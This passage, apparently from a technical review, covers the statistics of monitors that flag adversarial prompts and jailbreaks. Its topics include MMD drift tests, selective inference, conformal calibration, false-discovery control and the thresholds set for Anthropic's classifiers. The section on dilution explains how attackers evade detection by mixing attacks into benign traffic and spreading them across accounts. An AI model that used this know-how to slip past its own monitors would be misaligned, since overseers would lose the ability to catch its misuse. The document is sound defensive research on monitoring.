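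An engineer who has examples of an attack can also train the kernel once and reuse it. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an MMD kernel to separate clean from adversarial images, then freezes it for use on new batches. Like other features trained in advance, the kernel may miss a new kind of attack.

### Dilution and batch size

Zhang and colleagues also give a reason why a test of this kind is hard to evade. They prove that a two-class classifier's error rate on adversarial inputs exceeds its error rate on clean inputs by at most a certain distance between the two distributions. An attacker who makes adversarial inputs look more like clean ones must therefore accept a weaker attack. But the attacker can avoid this trade-off by mixing adversarial inputs with benign traffic. Each adversarial input keeps its full effect, while the distance between the batch and clean data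 shrinks in proportion to the fraction of adversarial inputs.

Dilution is especially effective against an MMD test, because the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the attack fraction ε. It equals ε²Δ², where Δ² is its value for a batch made up entirely of attacks. With n points in each sample, chance differences in the estimate are proportional to 1/n. The test detects the attack reliably when the signal exceeds these differences by some factor c, so that

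ε²Δ² ≥ c/n, or n ≥ c/(ε²Δ²).

Halving the attack fraction therefore quadruples the number of points the test needs in each sample. If 1,000 prompts are enough to detect a 10% attack, then a 5% attack needs 4,000, a 2.5% attack needs 16,000 and a 1% attack needs 100,000. By the same rule, the model-extraction detector would need test and reference windows of about 6,000 queries each to detect 5% attacks as often as it now detects 10% attacks.

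A learned detector can do better by finding a region with little benign traffic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are attacks and all 10 fall in one region. The excess is only one standard deviation if the region normally holds 100 benign prompts, but about three if it normally holds 10. Halving the attack fraction still requires about four times the data while the region contains many benign prompts. When it contains almost none, a handful of attacks stands out, and halving the fraction only doubles the batch size needed. This is why SPARKER can detect five points in the far tail.

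Grouping the traffic differently can also raise the attack fraction. If an engineer divides 10,000 prompts by account into ten equal batches and one batch contains all the attacks, that batch has ten times the attack fraction and a tenth of the prompts, so ε²n rises tenfold. The engineer then has to correct for running ten tests, which offsets part of the gain. An attacker who spreads the attacks evenly across accounts eliminates the gain.

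## Can selective inference correct for reusing the data?

Selective inference can correct for reusing the data when an engineer chooses from a short list of tests, but existing methods do not cover a neural network trained on the live batch. The engineer uses the whole batch both to choose a test from the list and to run it, then compares the statistic with its null distribution given that this test was chosen. If the false-alarm rate is at most 5% given each possible choice, it is at most 5% overall.

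### Testing the larger of two scores

Suppose an engineer computes one score at each of two layers, and under the null hypothesis the scores are independent standard normal variables. A one-sided 5% test of a layer chosen beforehand raises an alarm if that layer's score exceeds 1.645. If the engineer instead tests the larger of the two scores against that cutoff, the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

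The losing score determines the correction. If it is 1.0, the winner must be above 1.0, so its null distribution is a standard normal with everything below 1.0 removed. This is called a truncated normal distribution. A standard normal variable Z exceeds 1.0 with probability 0.159, so the corrected cutoff c has to satisfy

P(Z > c) = 0.05 × 0.159 ≈ 0.0079,

which gives c ≈ 2.41. The cutoff rises with the losing score:

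| Losing score | Corrected 5% cutoff |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.05 |

The p-value is P(Z > winner) / P(Z > loser). A winning score of 2.5 has a p-value of 0.04 if the other score is 1.0, but 0.76 if it is 2.4. The test can therefore miss a change that is obvious at both layers if their scores are close.

A single cutoff of about 1.95 would also give 5% false alarms here, since the larger of two independent scores exceeds it 5% of the time. That is enough for a monitor that only has to flag the batch. Conditioning on the selection also keeps the rate at 5% whichever layer is selected, which matters if the engineer then names the layer that changed.

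Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, illustrate the difference between conditional and unconditional guarantees with a simulation in which one candidate has a true mean of 4 and the others have a mean of 0. They computed 90% confidence intervals for the highest-scoring candidate, widened to allow for every candidate at once. The intervals contained that candidate's true mean in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% on average when a candidate with a mean of 0 scored highest. They therefore prefer conditional guarantees, but acknowledge that these can sometimes remove nearly all of a test's power.

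### A corrected test for combinations of kernels

Kübler and colleagues apply this idea to the MMD with several kernels. The correction needs statistics that are jointly normal under the null hypothesis, which rules out the usual MMD estimate, so they use the fast one mentioned earlier. This linear-time estimate takes two reference points x, x′ and two live points y, y′ at a time and computes

h = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y).

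Each point belongs to only one group, so values of h from different groups are independent. With d kernels, the d averages, each multiplied by the square root of the number of groups, form a vector τ. Under the null hypothesis, τ is approximately normal with mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which the engineer can estimate from the values of h.

The simplest version picks the kernel with the largest standardised score. Its null distribution is a standard normal truncated below at a point V, as in the two-layer example, but V now depends on the correlations. For two scores with variance 1 and correlation ρ,

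V = (loser − ρ × winner) / (1 − ρ).

Suppose the winning score is 2.5 and ρ is 0.8. If the losing score is 1.0, then V = −5 and almost no correction is needed. If the losing score is 2.4, then V = 2.0 and the cutoff is 3.05, so the test raises no alarm.

The version they recommend looks for the best weighted combination of kernels. It chooses the weights β to maximise the ratio of signal to noise,

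β·τ / √(βᵀΣβ).

If every β is allowed, the maximum follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the square root of a chi-squared variable like the one in the ten-dimensional example. With six kernels, the cutoff is then 3.55. But the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists the true squared MMDs for the d kernels. These are never negative, so Kübler and colleagues search only weights for which no entry of Σβ is negative.

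This still leaves infinitely many combinations, each with probability zero of winning, so conditioning on the exact winner is not straightforward. They condition instead on which entries of Σβ are non-zero at the maximum. If l of them are non-zero, the 5% cutoff is

- the 95th percentile of a chi distribution with l degrees of freedom, if l is 2 or more
- Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05 × (1 − Φ(V))), if l is 1, with Φ as in the deep kernel's power formula.

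The first case works because the direction of a standard normal vector is independent of its length. After rescaling, the test statistic is the length, and the direction helps determine which entries are non-zero. In the second case, V is never above 0, so the cutoff lies between 1.645 and 1.96.

With two independent scores of 2.5 and 2.4, both entries are non-zero and the statistic is √(2.5² + 2.4²), or about 3.47. This is well above the cutoff of 2.45, whereas the test of the larger score alone gave a p-value of 0.76. The next table gives each method's power for two independent scores with variance 1, when a real change raises the mean of one or both scores by 3.

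| Method | One score raised | Both scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| A raised score, chosen in advance | 91% | 91% |
| Larger score, single cutoff of 1.95 | 86% | 98% |
| Larger score, conditional cutoff | 81% | 51% |
| Best combination, conditional cutoff | 83% | 97% |
| Larger score on one half of the data, tested on the other half | 64% | 68% |

Splitting the data works better than the conditional test that selects only the higher score when both scores rise. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise together, so an engineer who wants to combine layers should avoid that test.

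### How the corrected test compares with splitting

Kübler and colleagues compared the combination test with splits that used 10% to 80% of the data to choose the weights. They ran 5,000 trials per setting on versions of the three earlier datasets where the two distributions differ, for example in variance or in the digits that appear. The corrected test kept false alarms at 5%, and no split had more power.

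The best split depended on the number of kernels. With one kernel there was nothing to choose, so any data used for selection was wasted. With six kernels on the variance problem, the split test did badly when either the smallest or the largest share of the data was used for selection. The corrected test needs no split, but it missed more changes when Kübler and colleagues added a kernel that carried no information about the difference.

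They found one exception among the tests that pick a single kernel. On the digit images with two kernels, a split that used 10% of the data for selection did slightly better than the conditional test. They suspect this happened because the truncation point V was sometimes very high, as it is when the two kernels score almost equally.

All these comparisons use the linear-time estimate, which loses much more precision than splitting the data does. With 1,000 points in each sample, it averages 500 values of h, while the usual estimate averages 499,500. Its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is therefore about 32 times that of the usual estimate. After an even split, the usual estimate still averages 124,750 values on the held-out half.

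The difference grows as attacks become rarer. When the attack fraction halves, the linear-time estimate needs 16 times as much data and the usual estimate needs four times as much, because the noise in the linear-time estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Kübler and colleagues recommend the linear-time version when data are plentiful and computing time is the main constraint. A monitor with a few hundred live prompts has little data, and computing time is not its main constraint.

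### Earlier kernel tests that select features

Yamada, Umezu and colleagues (2016), in *Post Selection Inference with Kernels*, describe what they believe is the first kernel-based test of this kind. It selects the features most strongly associated with an outcome, then tests each one. The method relies on the polyhedral lemma, from Lee and co-workers' work on linear regression. If the scores are jointly normal and the selection can be written as linear inequalities, then, with the parts of the data independent of it held fixed, each selected score has a truncated normal distribution.

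Choosing the highest scores fits this description because it means only that every selected score is higher than every unselected one. Selecting 30 features from 100 gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 inequalities, and a formula uses them to calculate a lower and an upper truncation point for each feature.

In *Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* (2018), Yamada, Wu and colleagues adapted the method to two-sample tests. They compute the MMD separately for each feature, keep the features with the largest values, and test whether each really differs between the samples. They also reduce the noise of the linear-time estimate by averaging h over randomly chosen pairs of observations, typically using ten times as many pairs as a sample has points. The average stays approximately normal if there are far fewer pairs than the square of the sample size.

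The power experiment used two-class datasets, treated all the original features as truly different between the classes, and added random features to bring the total to 100. The table shows how often three estimates found the original features, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The intended false-positive rate was 5%.

| Dataset | Linear-time | Blocks of 50 points | Ten random pairs per point |
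|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5% (5%) | 21% (11%) | 55% (7%) |
| Red wine | 15% (6%) | 33% (7%) | 74% (6%) |
| Australia | 8% (6%) | 39% (23%) | 69% (7%) |

The random-pair estimate greatly increases power but produces slightly too many false positives. The block estimate averages the usual MMD over separate blocks of data. Its false-positive rate can be too high when there are too few blocks for the average to be close to normal, as on the Australia dataset, where the rate was 23%.

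One of their checks resembles a test on activations. They passed real photographs through a trained image network, took the 512 numbers it computed for each, and compared two separate sets of 5,000 images. Over 1,000 runs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when nothing has changed.

Both methods set aside a third of the data to estimate the covariance matrix. This matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a monitor that treats each of 4,096 activation coordinates as a candidate. If the candidates are 32 layers instead, it has 528, which is far more practical.

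### What the neural-network versions condition on

Ichiro Takeuchi and co-authors have extended selective inference to several uses of trained neural networks. These methods treat the network as fixed and correct for using its output on the new data to choose which comparison to test.

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's decision. An analyst may want to test whether the marked pixels differ in average brightness from the rest. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) formally states the null hypothesis that they don't. But the same pixels determined which region was marked. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) corrects for this by computing the p-value conditional on that region being marked. In one example with no real difference, the uncorrected p-value was 0.00 and the corrected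 one was 0.43.

Related work applies selective inference to a change point detected by a recurrent network, an anomaly detected by a variational autoencoder, or the areas a vision transformer attends to. The most recent method, in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026), conditions on clusters. A fixed encoder compresses each data point, the standard k-means algorithm groups the compressed points, and the analyst tests whether two of the groups differ in one original feature.

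The calculation relies on the encoder being piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. While every unit stays on the same side of zero, the whole encoder is a linear function. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the difference z between the two groups' means for the chosen feature.
2. Hold fixed everything in the data that is independent of z, so that the possible datasets form a line, X(z) = a + bz.
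3. Move along the line, rerunning the encoder and the clustering, and record every interval of z that produces the original clusters.
4. Compare the observed z with a normal distribution restricted to those intervals.

The guarantee assumes that the data are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix. In simulations by Mizui and colleagues, the false-positive rate stayed near 5% when they estimated the variance from the data, but occasionally exceeded 5% when the noise was not normal.

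### Why conditioning on too much costs power

The same work shows how much power a test can lose by conditioning on unnecessary details. A simpler version requires the encoder's units and every clustering step to behave exactly as they did on the original data, instead of requiring only the same final clusters. It is still valid, because a 5% false-alarm rate in every narrower case averages to 5% overall. But it loses power because it compares z with a much smaller range of possibilities.

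In the two-layer example, scores of 2.5 and 1.0 give a p-value of 0.04. If the engineer also conditions on the winning score lying between 2.4 and 2.6, the p-value rises to 0.44, because 2.5 is typical within that range.

Mizui and colleagues applied both versions to measurements of gene activity. The table gives the share of genes that each test reported as different between one pair of clusters.

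| Data | Uncorrected | Same internal steps | Same final clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of immune cell | 72% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Three types of immune cell | 67% | 44% | 64% |
| Tumours of mixed risk | 58% | 3% | 24% |

Nobody knows which genes truly differ, so these figures do not measure power directly. But both corrected tests have the same guarantee, and the narrower one reports far fewer genes.

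Training on the live batch would make the selection event much more complicated. Mizui and colleagues state that their theory does not cover an encoder trained on the data under test, since the training would become part of the selection. A fixed network with 1,000 ReLU units evaluated on 2,000 activations has 2 million on-off states to track. Training it for 10,000 steps on all 2,000 activations raises that number to 20 billion, and the boundaries between states are no longer linear, because the weights at each step also depend on the data.

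Selective inference is unwieldy even for a linear classifier. If the weights start at zero and gradient descent minimises squared error, the weights after t steps are polynomials of degree 2t − 1 in the activations, which is degree 19,999 after 10,000 steps. Conditioning on the whole training path would avoid describing all the other paths that lead to the same detector, but would leave very little variation for the test to use.

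The engineer would also have to write down every other choice that depended on the batch, such as when to stop training or whether to restart a run that went badly. Neufeld and colleagues note that this approach is unlikely to suit an unrecorded exploration of the data. Permutation with retraining and benign replay avoid the problem because the engineer only has to rerun the procedure, not describe it mathematically.

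### Splitting each data point with added noise

Data thinning creates two independent versions of every data point, so that an engineer can train on one and test on the other without any conditional calculation. Suppose an activation coordinate X is normal with known variance σ². The engineer draws random noise W with variance σ²/4 and computes

A = X/2 + W and B = X/2 − W.

The covariance of A and B is σ²/4 − σ²/4 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Overfitting to A therefore cannot raise the false-alarm rate on B, just as with an ordinary split. Changing the amount of noise can shift more of the information to either version.

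Thinning, unlike an ordinary split, leaves a noisy copy of every rare attack prompt in both parts of the data. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one advantage over splitting when a few points have a large influence.

Their method, data fission, also allows the two versions to be dependent, provided the distribution of the second given the first is known apart from the parameter of interest, so it covers more kinds of data. An engineer can split a Poisson count into two independent counts by randomly assigning each event to one of them. A yes-or-no value can't be split this way, but the engineer can flip it with a known probability, train on the flipped values, and test the originals given the flipped ones. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this kind of conditional test can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software cannot do it.

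Both methods require the right family of distributions, and thinning normal data also requires the right variance. A small error in the variance matters much more in high dimensions. If the true variance of every coordinate is 5% larger than the engineer assumed, A and B have a correlation of 0.05/2.05, or about 0.024. In the earlier example of a learned difference in means, this hardly changes the false-alarm rate in ten dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions the correlations add up along the learned direction and raise the rate from 5% to about 35%.

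Thinning a short list of summary scores is safer than thinning raw activations. An engineer could compute a linear-time MMD at each of 32 layers, add noise to create two versions of the 32 scores, choose a layer using one version and test that layer using the other. The scores are approximately normal in large samples even if the activations are not, and their covariance matrix is small enough to estimate. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) develops this kind of randomisation for regression, where it gave more power than data splitting and worked with any selection rule.

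A compromise is to add noise only when choosing the test, then run the test on the original data and condition on the choice. In simulations with regression trees, Neufeld and colleagues found that this gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting or thinning for the same quality of selection. It also avoided the extremely wide intervals that full conditioning can produce when the selected option barely beats the alternatives. But unlike ordinary splitting, it still needs a separate derivation for each selection rule, and its guarantee assumes a known variance.

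## What do conformal methods guarantee for a single prompt?

A conformal method guarantees that a benign prompt raises a false alarm with probability at most α, provided that the prompt is exchangeable with the benign prompts in a calibration set. The engineer scores the new prompt with a fixed detector and raises an alarm if the score is high compared with the calibration scores. The guarantee does not cover detection, so even a useless detector can satisfy it. The limit α applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the threshold from one particular set can have a rate above α. Controlling the rate for that one threshold takes more calibration data.

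### The split conformal p-value

In the split version, the engineer trains a detector on one set of data, freezes it, and scores n separate benign prompts. The conformal p-value of a new prompt with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The proof uses the same rank argument as permutation tests and benign replay. Because the detector is fixed, a benign prompt's score is exchangeable with the n calibration scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when the scores are ranked from highest to lowest. The monitor raises an alarm only if the score is in the top α(n + 1) places, rounded down, so a benign prompt raises an alarm with probability at most α.

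The threshold is therefore the calibration score ranked α(n + 1), rounded down. As with shuffles and replays, a smaller α requires more calibration prompts, at least 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The guarantee also averages over all kinds of benign prompt. Suppose security researchers send 5% of benign traffic and the monitor flags 10% of their prompts. If it flags about 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies p-values that give more weight to similar calibration points. In its bicycle-hire example, a count that is ordinary at 8 a.m. may be very unusual at another time of day. A monitor could likewise check whether a score is unusual for a prompt's topic. This weighting leaves fewer relevant calibration points for each comparison, which Wu and colleagues partly offset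 by also learning from the test data.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

With 299 calibration prompts, the conformal threshold for a 1% false-alarm level is the third-highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate averages 1% over possible calibration sets, but about 42% of those sets give a threshold whose true rate is above 1%. If an operator keeps one of those thresholds for months, it is too low the whole time, as can happen with a reused set of replays.

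The operator can limit this risk by using a higher threshold. Call a benign score "extreme" if it is in the top α of the benign distribution. If the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only when fewer than k of the n calibration scores are extreme. For independent prompts with continuous scores, the number of extreme scores follows a binomial distribution, so

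P(true rate > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1).

The operator picks the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. The threshold then meets the false-alarm budget with confidence 1 − δ.

The strictest finite threshold is the highest calibration score, where k = 1. It fails only if none of the n scores is extreme, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

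| False-alarm budget | Benign units needed, 95% confidence | Benign units needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With fewer units, no threshold taken from the calibration scores is high enough, so the operator can meet the guarantee only by never raising an alarm. Even at these minimum sizes the threshold is strict, which lowers the detection rate. The next table shows how extra data relaxes the threshold for a 1% false-alarm budget.

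| Calibration prompts | Threshold for the average guarantee | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average false-alarm rate of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 3rd highest | Highest | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 84th highest | 0.84% |

Published evaluations can use fewer calibration prompts than the minimum. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, uses 200 prompts from a public instruction dataset to set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 1%. For the 1% budget, even setting the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores would leave a 13% chance that the true false-alarm rate is over budget. The study also calibrates and tests on real users' prompts, since a threshold set on curated prompts may not transfer to them.

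The binomial formula requires independent units, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. Suppose an operator calibrates on 300 turns from 20 conversations, and all the turns in a conversation get nearly the same score. The operator then has only about 20 independent scores. The chance that the highest of them is too low to keep the false-alarm rate within 1% is 82%, compared with 5% for 300 independent turns.

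### Letting the score learn from the prompts it judges

A fixed detector may miss a new kind of attack, but training a detector to separate the live prompts from the calibration prompts would reintroduce overfitting and invalidate the guarantee.

AdaDetect, which Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, avoids this by hiding which prompts are live:

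1. Split the benign reference prompts into a clean training set and a calibration set.
2. Pool the calibration prompts with the live prompts.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean training set from the pool.
4. Score the calibration and live prompts with the classifier and compute conformal p-values.

The calibration prompts and the benign live prompts have the same label, "pool", in the classifier's training data. If the classifier memorises that data, it raises the scores of both groups alike. Formally, reordering the pool must not change the trained classifier. Swapping a calibration prompt with a benign live prompt then only swaps their scores, so the scores remain exchangeable and the rank proof applies.

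Attacks occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them higher scores. Suppose the pool has 1,000 calibration prompts and 1,000 live prompts, 100 of which are attacks. Attacks then make up 5% of the pool. If a kind of prompt is r times as common among attacks as among benign prompts, it is 0.95 + 0.05r times as common in the pool as in the clean set. This ratio is 0.95 for prompts that never occur in attacks and 1.95 for prompts with r = 20. Because the ratio increases with r, the benign prompts in the pool do not change the ranking the classifier should learn. Marandon and colleagues show that ranking prompts by r gives the best possible power.

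They do make it harder to learn. With a single attack in the pool, the ratio for r = 20 is only about 1.01, so the classifier has almost no signal to learn from. AdaDetect gives a result for each prompt, but it needs a batch containing several similar attacks to do much better than a fixed detector.

The published formula also counts only the calibration scores strictly above the new score. This makes no difference when there are no ties, but if every score were the same, every prompt would get the smallest possible p-value. An engineer whose classifier gives coarse scores should count ties as well.

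### Controlling false discoveries among many prompts

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate per prompt is low. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million prompts, so only about 8% of the flagged prompts will be attacks.

The false-discovery rate is the expected share of flagged prompts that are benign, counted as zero when the monitor flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it at a chosen level α for a batch of m prompts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k prompts. For example, if four of ten prompts have p-values of 0.002, 0.006, 0.013 and 0.021 and the other six are above 0.1, then at α = 0.1 the cutoffs rise from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps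 of 0.01, and the procedure flags those four prompts.

If the whole batch is benign, every flagged prompt is a false discovery. The false-discovery rate is then the probability of flagging anything, so keeping it at or below 10% also limits false alarms to 10% of such batches.

Conformal p-values for different prompts depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is of a positive kind under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, and Marandon and colleagues extended the result to AdaDetect. The conformal p-values of Wu and colleagues are individually valid but lack this form of dependence, so they need a more elaborate procedure.

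The calibration set also has to be large enough for the p-values to get as low as the cutoffs. Flagging M prompts out of m at a false-discovery rate of α takes about m/(αM) benign calibration prompts. For a batch of 10,000 prompts and a 10% false-discovery rate, that is 2,000 calibration prompts if the procedure can flag 50 at once, but 100,000 if it can flag only one.

### Averaging over splits with e-values

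The monitor can flag different prompts depending on how the reference data is randomly split. Averaging p-values over splits requires a correction, such as doubling the average. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) averages e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. The average of several e-values is still an e-value, even if they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

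For each split, the method finds the score threshold that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would use. A prompt below the threshold gets an e-value of 0. A prompt at or above it gets

e = (1 + number of calibration prompts) / (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the threshold).

For example, if four of 999 calibration scores reach the threshold, each live prompt that reaches it gets a value of 1,000/5 = 200. The method averages each prompt's values over all the splits. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th highest average is at least m/(αk), and flags the k prompts with the highest averages.

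This controls the false-discovery rate, and the proof is short. Each flagged prompt has an average e of at least m/(αk), so 1/k is at most αe/m. Each benign prompt among the k flagged adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most α/m times the sum of e over all benign prompts. Bashari and colleagues prove that the expected value of this sum is at most m, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof needs a bound only on the sum, so individual benign prompts may have an expected e above 1.

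Averaging favours prompts that stand out in every split. With 1,000 live prompts and a 10% false-discovery rate, a prompt with an average of 200 qualifies if the monitor flags at least 50 prompts in all. If the prompt reaches the threshold in only half of the splits, its average falls to 100 and the monitor has to flag at least 100 prompts. Averaging makes the results more stable, but weaker attacks can go unflagged.

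### Using all the reference data

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids splitting the reference prompts by using all of them for both training and calibration. To judge one live prompt, the engineer adds it to the n reference prompts and trains a detector whose result does not depend on the order of those n + 1 prompts. If the live prompt is benign, the detector treats it exactly like the others, so its score is exchangeable with theirs even though the detector was trained on all of them.

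The detector can still learn from the rest of the batch. For instance, the engineer can train it to separate the n + 1 prompts from the other live prompts, which may contain similar attacks. This requires a new detector for each live prompt, or 10,000 detectors for a batch of 10,000. Training one detector for the whole batch takes less computation, but the training then must not depend on the order of the combined reference and live prompts, so it cannot use the labels "reference" and "live".

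The resulting p-values can depend on one another in complicated ways, especially if the engineer chooses the best type of model for each prompt. Lee and colleagues give an example where this dependence makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceed its target false-discovery rate. They use e-values instead, since the proof above allows any dependence. They report higher power than existing methods in simulations and on a dataset of ordinary and malicious prompts, even when reference data are scarce.

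### One threshold for a whole response

A monitor that checks a response as the model writes it can raise a false alarm at every check. If it makes 100 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it interrupts 63% of safe responses. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count false alarms per response rather than per step. A separate model scores safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold.

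A safe response causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold. The engineer can therefore reduce each safe calibration response to its lowest score and calibrate on those numbers. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, which for this yes-or-no error gives the same rule as the split conformal p-value. Their stricter version controls the false-alarm rate for a single calibration set with a stated confidence. It uses a general bound, which gives a threshold at least as strict as the one from the binomial formula above.

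They compared both versions with e-valuators, which train a separate statistical model for each step and accumulate evidence in a sequential test. In one experiment, the monitors looked for wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the e-valuator that stayed within its false-alarm limit, but did so earlier, after about half of the steps. Another e-valuator caught more when the limit was strict, but on Mistral-7B it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%.

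The quality of the score mattered more than the calibration method. On harmful text, a scorer trained to judge individual tokens caught nearly all of the unsafe responses. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard caught less than 80%. A dedicated scoring model caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong math solutions at a 30% false-alarm level, while the generator's token probabilities caught about half. These false-alarm levels are far higher than a chatbot with millions of users could accept.

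### When many prompts share a score

Conformal calibration can greatly reduce a detector's power if the detector gives only a few distinct scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated three email classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails for a 1% false-alarm level. One was BERT, a small language model trained for the task. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, older general-purpose models asked for a probability of phishing. The table compares conformal thresholds with ordinary ones tuned on validation data.

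| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Detection, ordinary | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With only ten distinct scores, the threshold can move only in large steps. If one threshold gives more than 1% false alarms, the conformal rule requires the next stricter one, which for GPT-4o gave 0.1% false alarms and missed many more attacks. Rescaling the scores does not help, because tied emails stay tied. Claude's 4% false-alarm rate is too far above 1% to be sampling error, since the validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails. The more likely cause is how the ordinary rule handled a large group of emails tied at the threshold.

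Finer scores recovered some of the lost power. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random sampling and averaged three scores per email, which raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Detection at the conformal threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random would also bring the false-alarm rate closer to the allowed limit, but the same email could then pass on one run and fail on another.

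Calibration reduced needless reviews by cutting BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails when 2% of emails were malicious. Bista and colleagues also assign different actions to different p-values, from analyst review at 0.10 or below to automatic blocking at 0.005 or below. The guarantee covers each action together with all stricter ones, so up to 10% of legitimate emails may still need some human attention.

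### Calibrating on paraphrases

Calibration can also show that a detector's apparent success depended on a high false-alarm rate. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five widely used detectors on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts. The prompts came from two collections of harmless requests that can look harmful, so the false-alarm rates are probably much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The method assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, and uses the paraphrases' scores to set a separate threshold for each prompt.

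| | Default thresholds | Calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paraphrases flagged | 5–92% | 11–23% |
| Jailbreaks detected | 36–100% | 10–42% |

The calibrated false-alarm rate is probably still high because each threshold is set using only a few paraphrases. With r paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(r + 1), so a monitor that flags a prompt when the prompt scores higher than all its paraphrases has a false-alarm rate of 1/9, or 11%, with eight paraphrases and 20% with four. Punjabi describes most of the calibrated detectors as close to a "structural floor", which fits this explanation. A 1% false-alarm rate would require at least 99 paraphrases of every prompt. Pooling calibration scores across prompts, as the audit's split-conformal variant does, is much more practical.

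After calibration, four of the five detectors caught only 10–14% of jailbreaks, about the rate at which the detectors flagged benign paraphrases. At these thresholds, an alarm from one of these four is hardly evidence of a jailbreak. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, caught 42%.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their thresholds

Anthropic chooses a classifier's threshold to meet a target refusal rate on benign traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their experiments, the researchers usually set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This resembles split conformal calibration. It takes at least 2,995 independent conversations to be 95% confident that the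 refusal rate is no higher than 0.1%. WildChat has about a million, so the main uncertainty is whether they represent Anthropic's own traffic. Two systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, both below the target.

Anthropic applies a different rule to the first stage of a two-stage system, where an alarm only sends the conversation to a classifier that uses more compute. In one such system, it set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final version uses an activation probe as the first stage and combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated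 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of traffic.

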